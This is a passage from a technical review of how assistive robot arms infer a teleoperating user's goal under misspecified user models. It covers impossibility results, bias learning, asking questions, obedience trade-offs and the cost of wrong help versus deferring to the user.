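- The person wants nothing and follows π anyway.
- The person is perfectly rational, and all they want is to take the actions that π prescribes.
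- The person hates taking those actions and always does what they hate most.

Another pair reverses both halves of the true explanation, so that the person wants the opposite and always plans to fail. It is about as simple as the true explanation. The noisily rational model contains a version of this pair. A user with β = −1 and a goal at 210 degrees makes every push with the same probability as a user with β = 1 and a goal at 30 degrees.

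The argument that simplicity favours the absurd pairs is less certain than the rest. It assumes that the sensible pair is considerably more complex because that pair has to specify the size of every bias, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer only as a conjecture. They also acknowledge that program length depends on the programming language, and that the sensible pair could be the shortest in a contrived language. The argument about the reversed pair does not depend on the conjecture, but it still assumes a reasonable language.

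Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they err, and that no amount of observation can supply them. They infer that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes.

### What this means for a robot with a short list

The theorem places no limits on what a person wants or how they err, but the designer of an assistive arm usually does. Requiring β to be positive excludes users who plan to fail, and a list of physical goals excludes users who only want to push the stick. If the designer also assumes that the user's error is a fixed angle, a steady path at 30 degrees has only two explanations, one in which the user wants A and one in which the user wants B. If the designer allows for unlisted goals, however, a goal could lie in any direction, and each possible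 goal has a matching error that would explain the path.

A designer could rank the explanations by assuming small errors are more common than large ones. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, an error of 30 degrees is 29 times as likely as one of 60, so the robot should favour B. The assumption is sensible, but it gives the wrong answer for the user who wants A.

In another respect, a short list of goals makes the problem easier, because the robot only has to pick the right one. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a theoretical result that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward function, but a robot with a list still picks A when the user misjudges the stick by 40 degrees. Some ambiguities also don't affect the choice of goal, such as the one *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026)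 points out between a different β and a rescaled reward.

The robot can also infer the goal from how a physical task ends. If the user grasps a cup and stops steering, the robot can assume they wanted the cup and use the recording to learn how they steer when they want it. This is a normative assumption too, but a mild one. It fails when the robot brought the user to the wrong cup and they gave up. The robot also infers the goal too late to help with the task in progress.

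### Learning biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how few assumptions are enough in practice. They simulated people who moved around small grids, each containing seven squares with positive or negative rewards. The simulated people used six kinds of planner, each with and without random noise. One was optimal, two overvalued immediate rewards, one looked only a few steps ahead, and two misjudged how likely a move was to go wrong. The robot had to infer the rewards without being told which planner it was observing.

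Shah and colleagues used a neural network to represent the planner and compared several ways of training it. In every case the robot then planned with the rewards it had inferred, and they measured how much of the best possible true reward it obtained. These are the averages over all 12 simulated people:

| How the robot models the person's planning | Share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
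| Assumes it is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumes it is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learns it from other tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns it without known rewards, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learns it without known rewards or that starting point | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the impossibility result. With 8,000 examples of behaviour but no assumption about how good the person was at the tasks, the robot learned almost nothing useful. Both successful methods assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. One also needs tasks with known rewards, much like the calibration session for learning a user's internal dynamics model, and the other needs the person to be close to optimal.

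Shah and colleagues concluded that the gain from learning biases was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. For the optimal person, an exact planner scored 98.1% and the network trained on known rewards scored 86.9%. But their full results support this conclusion only for people without noise. The exact planner did very badly with several of the noisy people, scoring 8.7% with two of them, and averaged 71.9% over all 12. Since real users are noisy, learning looks more worthwhile than the paper suggests.

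The results are less encouraging when the person is mistaken about the robot. The closest case is the overconfident planner, which underestimated how often its moves would go wrong. For this planner, learning from known rewards scored 82.1%, while assuming optimality scored 87.5%. With noise added, learning scored 79.2% and assuming noisy rationality scored 84.1%. Shah and colleagues tested only simulated people, none of whom consistently mistook one direction for another.

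When the robot does know what kind of mistake a person makes, the mistake can help it infer the person's rewards. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards and a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so the robot can't tell from their path which one is. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so their path reveals it.

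### Evidence that separates the causes

The robot can distinguish most of the causes by giving the user practice tasks with known goals, which let it measure the user's error directly. If the user is accurate in practice but later takes a path that no listed goal explains, an unlisted goal is a more likely cause than user error. This reasoning fails if something has changed since practice, such as the joystick being knocked out of position.

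Observing the user on varied tasks also helps the robot tell which assumption failed, because an error in using the stick recurs across tasks, whereas an unlisted goal is usually confined to one setting. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a proof that observing a person in sufficiently different environments lets a robot apply the inferred rewards in new ones, even if it cannot determine those rewards completely. Such results normally assume that the robot knows how the person plans. Armstrong and Mindermann show that variety alone is not enough when the robot lacks this knowledge, so it also has to assume, as Shah and colleagues do, that the user errs in the same way each time.

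The shape of a single path can also help show which assumption failed. If A and B are close enough for their directions to change as the arm moves, the three users' paths all start at 30 degrees but soon diverge. The user who misjudges the stick keeps aiming at A, so the arm always moves 60 degrees to the right of A's current direction and follows a spiral. By the time the arm has travelled half the original distance to A, it is heading at about 59 degrees. With the user who always pushes to the left of B, the arm curves the other way and is heading at about 11 degrees after the same distance. With the user who has the unlisted goal, it is still heading at 30 degrees. This test works only if the robot adds no motion of its own while it observes, and a user who steers around an obstacle could produce similar curves.

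Frequent changes in the robot's guess are another possible sign. When Belsare and colleagues tested a list-based robot with a target missing from its list, it switched between the two listed objects, with high confidence each time. A robot could treat such switching as a sign that neither goal is right, though they did not test this. Their later feedback study suggests that switching can also happen because users adjust their steering to a robot whose behavior they cannot interpret.

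Gaze and speech could help the robot tell which assumption failed because they do not depend on the joystick. A user who misjudges how the joystick moves the arm will probably still look at the intended object while the arm heads somewhere else, and can still name it. A user whose goal is missing from the robot's list will tend to look at that goal. However, people also look at the gripper and at obstacles, and some people who need assistive arms have difficulty speaking or controlling their gaze.

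### Asking the user

In the running example, the robot can tell which assumption failed by asking two questions. If the user says they do not want B, they must want A or something unlisted, and the robot can find out which by asking about A. If they do want A, the arm's path at 30 degrees shows that they are misjudging the stick. The theorem still applies to the answers, since they are behaviour too, but the assumption that people usually answer honestly is easier to accept than most assumptions about steering.

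*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies this approach to robots that learn from demonstrations. Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table, sometimes passing close to a laptop and sometimes keeping well away from it. They may not care about the laptop, or they may care but have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. Merker and colleagues give each feature of the motion its own β, representing how much attention the person paid to it. If this β is close to zero, every preference about that feature explains the demonstrations about equally well.

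Their robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares that variation with simulations of people who did or did not attend to the feature. A language model supplies a prior about which features are likely to matter. The robot then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind. In simulation and in a study with a real arm, these targeted requests recovered people's preferences significantly better than random requests or just collecting more demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses a similar diagnosis to choose which pairs of movements to ask a person to compare. Comparing movements takes less effort than demonstrating them. Both methods can ask only about things the robot already represents, so a robot built this way could not name a goal missing from its model.

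A robot can also use its motion to check its guess about the user's goal. Liu and colleagues argue that users cannot quickly notice a wrong guess when the most efficient movement towards the guessed goal would also suit their own. If the robot moves in a way that makes its guess obvious, the user can object sooner. The objection shows that the guess is wrong but not which assumption failed, since a user who misjudges how the stick moves the robot and a user whose goal is not on the robot's list would both object.

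### Choosing between acting, asking and learning

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a robot that chooses its response according to the kind of uncertainty it has. The robot follows written instructions phrased like speech, and a person steers it only to correct it when it asks. It generates ten possible movements and predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model describes these outcomes in words, then estimates how likely each one is to match the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option.

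Conformal prediction turns these estimates into a set of plausible options. The researchers labelled the right answers for 80 combinations of scene and instruction, half of them ambiguous, and used these to set a threshold. The set should contain the right answers at least 85% of the time in similar situations. If the set contains one movement, the robot executes it. If it contains several options, the robot asks a question. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to take over and learns from the correction.

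The vision-language model is often overconfident, so Yuan and colleagues first have it list what the user might mean. If a user asks the robot to put a block in the hole on their "dominant-hand side" and all ten movements use the right-hand hole, the model tends to choose the right-hand hole. Listing the possible meanings makes it consider that the user may be left-handed, in which case none of the movements would be correct.

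On a real arm that sorted cups, an uncalibrated version of the system raised the success rate by 45% with clear instructions but only 15% with ambiguous ones. Calibration and questions added another 15% for the ambiguous instructions. Each of these success rates comes from only 20 trials. With both additions, people physically intervened in 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when they decided when to step in and 16% when the robot asked for help because several copies of its policy disagreed.

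The three responses correspond roughly to helping with a listed goal, asking which goal the user wants, and learning a new one. The system has no response for a user who misunderstands the controls. Yuan and colleagues use "incapable" to mean that the robot's own policy cannot do the task. A similar system for teleoperation would probably infer that the user who misjudges the stick clearly wants B, and act on that. Its guarantee would cover that user only if the calibration data included people with the same problem, labelled with their actual goals.

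No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested directly whether a teleoperated robot can distinguish between a missing goal, a mistaken belief and clumsy steering. Researchers could set up such a test fairly easily by secretly rotating the joystick for some participants, giving others a goal that is not on the robot's list, adding random noise to the inputs of the rest, and counting how often the robot identifies the right cause.

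## What a wrong user model costs, and what deferring to the user costs

A robot that cannot identify which of its assumptions has failed can either assist and risk helping wrongly, or leave control to the user. The better choice depends on how much damage the wrong user model does and how much the user loses without assistance.

### How large an error has to be

Suppose the user in the running example wants A but misjudges the stick, so the arm moves δ degrees to the right of where they meant it to go. Each push then changes the log-odds of A by

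β · (cos δ − sin δ)

This is positive if δ is below 45 degrees and negative if it is above. If the user's error is less than 45 degrees, the robot still reaches A, and the assistance corrects the error by moving straight towards A. With a larger error, the robot goes to B, and the probability it assigns to B keeps rising. Close to the threshold, the probabilities change slowly. With β = 1 and identical pushes, the robot assigns 95% probability to A after nine pushes if the error is 30 degrees, but needs 120 if the error is 44 degrees. At 46 degrees, it assigns 95% probability to B after 120 pushes.

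The threshold also depends on which way the arm veers. If it veers left, away from B, the user can be off by up to 135 degrees before B becomes the better explanation. Misjudging the stick by 60 degrees to the right doesn't hurt a user who wants B, because each push adds 1.37 to the log-odds of B, more than a straight push would.

When pushes are noisy, the robot can become confident in the wrong goal even if the user's error is below the threshold. Suppose the user who wants A is off by 40 degrees and their pushes also scatter as the model expects at β = 1. The average push still favours A, but only by 0.055, while individual pushes have a standard deviation of 0.94. After 100 pushes, A leads only about 72% of the time, and in almost one case in five the robot is more than 95% sure of B. Most tasks would end long before the evidence reliably favoured A.

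### When the goal is not on a list

Some of what users want varies continuously, such as where to put a cup down or how far to keep it from a laptop. In these cases, the robot's conclusion shifts gradually as the error in its user model grows, with no threshold. If the robot had to infer any direction on the circle instead of choosing between A and B, a user who misjudged the stick by 10 degrees would lead it to infer a direction 10 degrees off.

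Hong and colleagues asked whether a nearly correct user model guarantees a nearly correct reward in general. Their first theorem shows that it does not. For any set of recorded continuous actions and any assumed model, there could be a person whose behaviour differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose true reward is very far from the one the robot infers. To prove this, they construct a person who especially favours the exact recorded actions, but only when their true reward is one the robot would not infer. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely. Someone using a joystick is even less likely to behave this way, because nobody's hand is steady enough to favour one exact angle over those right beside it.

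Their second theorem is more encouraging. Under an extra condition,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) · average divergence

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the person's behaviour from the model's predictions, and c is a positive constant. Because the error is squared, a designer has to cut the divergence to a quarter to halve the guaranteed limit on the error. In the example with directions anywhere on the circle, with β = 1, a misjudgement of 10 degrees gives a divergence of 0.0068 and one of 60 degrees gives 0.22. The divergence grows 33-fold and the squared error 36-fold, so they are close to proportional, as in the theorem.

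The extra condition is strong log-concavity. The logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameter, must curve downwards everywhere by at least an amount set by c. Once an action's probability starts to fall as the parameter rises, it therefore cannot increase again as the parameter rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple counterexample, a small grid in which going up is the best move when the parameter is low or high but not in between.

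Whether the condition holds in teleoperation depends on what the robot infers. If it infers how much the user cares about several features of the motion, the exponential form of the noisily rational model guarantees that the curve never bends upwards, although it may become nearly flat. The condition fails if the robot infers the goal's direction on a circle. As that direction rotates away from a push, the push becomes less likely, but it becomes more likely again once the goal has passed the opposite side. The squared error still grew almost in proportion to the divergence in that example, so the condition is not always necessary. The theorem also requires the condition to hold for the real person, which a designer can't check in advance.

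The theorem does not apply when the robot chooses from a list of goals, because it then has no parameter that could change gradually. A user model that is off by 46 degrees is only slightly worse than one that is off by 44, but the robot ends up at a different goal.

For someone with a false internal dynamics model, Hong and colleagues derive a limit on the divergence itself:

divergence ≤ 2 · N · R_max · Δ / (1 − γ)²

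N is the number of possible actions, R_max is the largest reward in one step, and γ is the discount. Δ is the largest total difference between the probabilities the person assigns to the next states and the true probabilities. This limit is very loose. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and γ = 0.98, as in the paper's grid experiments, it is 75,000 times Δ. For an arm that moves exactly as commanded, Δ is 2, its maximum, whether the user misjudges the stick by one degree or by 60, because the arm never ends up exactly where the user expected.

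### Experiments with false beliefs about the controls

The experiments are more informative about typical errors. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person walked towards a goal past lava, and 30% of their moves went in a different direction from the one they chose. The person underestimated this risk, and the robot had to infer how much they valued the goal. The error in the inferred value grew with the divergence, without sudden jumps. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, where the robot had to infer the position of the landing pad from a simulated player who misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft.

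Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. Players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways to reach the landing pad. The researchers trained one policy to imitate all ten players, then gave the robot a series of user models that mixed this policy with near-optimal play in different proportions. The more weight a model gave to the imitation policy, the more accurately the robot inferred the pad's location.

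This supports the view that better user models help, but the test conditions were favourable. Every step in the series moved the model directly towards the correct one, whereas a designer who corrects one error may leave others or introduce new ones. Pooling data from ten people also removed their individual habits.

### Assuming noisy rationality when people are biased

Chan, Critch and Dragan reached a more pessimistic result in *Human irrationality*. They simulated people with various biases, such as short-sightedness or overestimating their control over chance, in small random environments with 64 possible rewards. When the robot knew the bias, it could infer the reward about as well as from a rational person, and sometimes better. When it instead assumed the person was noisily rational, its inferences could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior.

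The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. Hong and colleagues measured how far the inferred reward was from the true one. Chan and colleagues measured the logarithm of the probability that the robot gave to the true reward, a score that gives no credit for near misses and severely penalizes confident errors. By that measure, the user who misjudges the stick by 60 degrees is much worse off with inference than without it, because the probability of A falls from 50% in the robot's prior to 2.5% after ten pushes. This measure is more relevant when the possible goals are separate objects, since fetching the wrong cup doesn't help the user, even if it was near the right one.

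Chan and colleagues also found that the robot often needs to know only the type of bias, not its exact strength, to do much better than if it assumes noisy rationality. Modeling short-sightedness helped even when the robot assumed the wrong form of it. This agrees with the example of the misjudged stick, where an approximate correction is enough. Their experiments used only simulated people.

### Misjudging what the user could have done

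A robot can also infer the wrong preference if it misjudges which options a person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they never noticed the cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two infers that they chose the expensive one for its flashy packaging.

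Control modes create the same problem in teleoperation. Suppose the user wants a listed goal at 60 degrees, but the current mode lets them push only forward, back, left or right. Their best option is to push straight ahead, towards A. With β = 10, if the robot assumes that they could have pushed in any direction, three such pushes give A a probability of 98% against the goal at 60 degrees. If the robot accounts for the four available directions, A gets 52%, because a user with either goal would almost certainly have pushed straight ahead.

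In simulations on grids with lava, Freedman and colleagues measured regret, the reward a robot lost compared with one that had a correct list of the person's options. Regret averaged close to zero when the best possible demonstration was available to the person and on the robot's list. When that demonstration was on the list but unavailable to the person, average regret was 0.23 if the list also included everything the person could do and 2.06 if it left out some of those options. In the worst cases, the person chose the least bad of several terrible paths. The robot compared that path only with better ones and inferred that the person preferred long paths through lava. Median regret was zero in every category, so a few cases with very high regret account for the high average.

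Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers lean towards assuming the person had many options, which makes these reversals less likely. This would not help the user with four directions, because the robot already assumes too many. Fortunately, the robot always knows which mode the user is in.

### A stricter standard

Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic than Hong and colleagues. They study inverse reinforcement learning, the general task of inferring a reward function from behaviour, and conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. The earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) looked for the exact conditions under which each standard model of behaviour tolerates errors.

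They object to measuring reward error by squared distance. Two small rewards can be very close and still rank all behaviour in opposite orders, if one is the negative of the other. Doubling a reward can also create a large distance without changing which behaviour is best. Their own measure is zero exactly when two rewards rank every policy in the same order. They also criticize strong log-concavity as an opaque condition that Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined.

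Skalse and Abate's standard is a guarantee that covers every reward under consideration, and it requires that the robot's model could have produced the observed behaviour exactly. That requirement is too strict for a short list of goals. If β is fixed and only A and B are on the list, the model can produce just two patterns of steering, so a user who misjudges the stick by one degree violates the requirement even though the robot still infers the right goal. Skalse and Abate note that it may be possible to drop the requirement in some cases. Their pessimism applies more strongly to robots that learn open-ended preferences than to robots that pick from a few objects.

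### When a robot with a wrong model should obey

Deferring to the user avoids all of these errors, but the user makes errors too. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) analysed a model in which a person gives an order at every step, and the robot either obeys or does something else that it thinks the person would prefer. If the robot's model of the person is correct, acting on its best inference does at least as well on average as always obeying. Always obeying is the best policy only if the person never makes mistakes. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by overruling them, but the longer it takes to learn what they want.

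When the model is wrong, the result depends on the kind of error. If the robot assumes the wrong amount of noise, but acts on whichever objective makes the orders most probable, it behaves exactly as it would have with the right amount. Similarly, in the running example, β affects how fast the belief moves but not which goal it favours. If the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot disobeys too often and may do worse than one that always obeys. If the model includes things the person doesn't care about, the robot obeys more often and still does better than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend richer models and a bias towards obedience.

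They also propose a test for a missing feature. A robot that acts on the most probable objective should nearly always obey the person's first order, so if it would refuse that order, its model is probably missing something and it should obey. In the running example, a first push at 170 degrees is not the best action for A or B, so the test would flag it. But a push at 80 degrees from a slightly careless user who wants A is not the best action for either goal, so the test would flag that too. The designer would have to allow some tolerance, and any tolerance would make the test miss users with an unlisted goal close to A.

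In this model, giving an order takes no effort, so the only drawback of obeying the person is that some of their orders are bad. But many users of assistive arms want help because steering takes effort.

### What users lose while the robot waits

In the feeding study by Javdani and colleagues, the blending method assisted only 31% of the time. Compared with direct teleoperation, it reduced total joystick movement but made no significant difference to success, completion time or the number of mode switches.

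The timing of the help mattered as much as the amount. A robot that waits until it is certain of the user's goal can withhold help that does not depend on the goal. The hardest part of the task was turning the fork to point downwards. This turn was the same for every bite, but it came at the start, when the robot was still unsure which bite the user wanted. One participant complained that "most of the hard work was done by me". With hindsight optimization, which helped from the start, eight of the 22 participants never switched modes.

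The study also found costs when the robot did not defer to the user. A fully autonomous robot was the fastest, but it chose the bite itself, and participants tended to prefer direct teleoperation, though the difference was not statistically significant. Even with hindsight optimization, when people tried to correct a small error in where the camera had located the food, the robot sometimes moved the fork back to the wrong spot.

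### Direct control with few or noisy inputs

Handing back control takes more work from the user when the input device controls fewer dimensions of movement at a time. A sip-and-puff device, a tube that turns the user's breath into a few commands, may control only one. The arm in the feeding study would then need six modes instead of three. If a command steps through the modes in a fixed order and the user is equally likely to need any of the others next, each change takes 1.5 steps on average with three modes and three steps with six.

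Javdani and colleagues cite interviews with owners of assistive arms. These owners generally do not try to eat with the arms because it takes too much effort, although eating independently is one of the things people most want from one. For these users, direct control of the arm can mean the task does not get done.

Decoding a user's pushes from brain signals makes them noisier. Suppose one user's pushes scatter as the model expects at β = 1, and another's scatter much more widely, as at β = 0.2. The first user's average push moves the arm 45% as far towards the goal as a perfect push, and the second user's only 10%, so under direct control the second user takes about 4.5 times as long. But a robot that knows how noisy each user is needs about 22 times as many pushes from the second user to become 95% sure of the goal, roughly 150 instead of seven. If it waits until it is that sure before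 helping, the second user, who needs more help, also waits longer for it.

Most experiments underestimate how much users lose when the robot defers to them. Zurek and colleagues found that their confidence-aware robot did about as well as no assistance on unknown tasks, but their participants were young adults using a keyboard, who could tolerate having no assistance. Still, a user with a disability may also prefer direct teleoperation, as did the man with quadriplegia who tested SAPS.

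### Setting the user's share by capability

If the best division of control depends on what the user and the robot can each do, the robot could measure those abilities directly. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes methods that adjust the level of autonomy to the user's expertise and training, and another that estimates how well the manipulation is going.

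Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026), in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, measure the robot's capability instead. They argue that a robot can be right about what the user wants and still be bad at doing it. One neural network picks the likeliest of a fixed set of instructions, such as stacking the blue cube on the red one. Another network, which generates the arm's movements, produces four versions of its next movement. If these differ widely or are jerky, the robot treats itself as less capable. The rule is

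user's share = 1 / (1 + exp(5 · (p · q − 0.4) − d))

Here p is the robot's confidence in the instruction, q is its estimated capability, and d measures how far the two commands disagree, from 0 for the same direction to 1 for opposite directions. When p and q are both 1 and the commands agree, the user keeps 5% of the control. If q falls to 0, the user's share rises to 88%. A robot that ignores capability behaves as though q were always 1, so when p is 1 it leaves the user 12% of the control even if they are pushing in the opposite direction.

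Twelve people used a small robot arm to move and stack cubes and Lego pieces. They succeeded in 92% of trials with this rule, 83% with direct teleoperation, 44% when the robot used only its confidence in the instruction, and 10% with an equal split of control. With objects missing from the robot's training data, they succeeded in 25% of trials under the rule that ignored capability and 71% with direct teleoperation.

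The advantage over direct teleoperation is small, about four trials out of 48, and practice may explain it, because everyone did the unassisted trials first. The failures of the other two rules are more informative, because they show that assistance from a robot that was often bad at the task was far worse than none in this experiment. However, Du, Bowman and Zhang estimate how consistently the robot moves, not whether its model of the user is right, so a robot skilled at reaching for B would still take control from a user who misjudges the stick.

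### Comparing wrong help with no help

A designer has to compare the time that correct help saves with the time that wrong help costs. If G is the gain when the help is right and L is the loss when it is wrong, helping pays on average as long as the proportion of tasks with wrong help is below

G / (G + L)

In the running example, suppose perfect, full-strength pushes would reach the goal in ten seconds, and the robot is sure of A throughout. Its help is right if the user wants A and wrong if the user wants the unlisted goal at 170 degrees, which is the same distance away. In the second case, the user aims to one side to cancel the robot's sideways pull. The table compares the two users whose pushes scatter as at β = 1 and β = 0.2.

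| User's noise | User's share | No help | Right help | Wrong help | Helping pays if wrong in fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.95 | 22 s | 21 s | 23 s | 60% of tasks |
| β = 1 | 0.75 | 22 s | 17 s | 37 s | 27% of tasks |
| β = 0.2 | 0.95 | 101 s | 69 s | 112 s | 73% of tasks |
| β = 0.2 | 0.75 | 101 s | 31 s | never arrives | depends on the cost of failure |

With only 5% of the control, the robot saves the noisier user 31 seconds when it is right and slows them down by 11 seconds when it is wrong, so it could be wrong in most tasks and still save time overall.

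More help saves this user much more time, but they can no longer overrule the robot. Even with more than half of the control, a user can move the arm in any direction only if their pushes are precise. The noisier user's pushes largely cancel out, so a robot that is wrong about their goal stops them from reaching it if it has more than about 9% of the control. For the other user, the limit is about 31%. If failure means waiting ten minutes for someone to come and help, a robot with a quarter of the control is worth having only if it is wrong in fewer than 12% of tasks. Dragan and Srinivasa's comparison of timid and aggressive assistance pointed to the same trade-off, although its participants could push back against the robot.

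The calculation includes only time, not spilled drinks, fatigue or the user's sense of control. It also requires an estimate of how often the user's goal is missing from the robot's model. Neither the robot's belief nor laboratory studies can provide this estimate, because the belief doesn't show how often the goal is missing, and in the studies the researchers decide how often it is. Zurek and colleagues, for instance, made two of their three tasks unknown to the robot. To find the real proportion, a designer would have to record what people try to do with an assistive arm at home, including the tasks they give up on.
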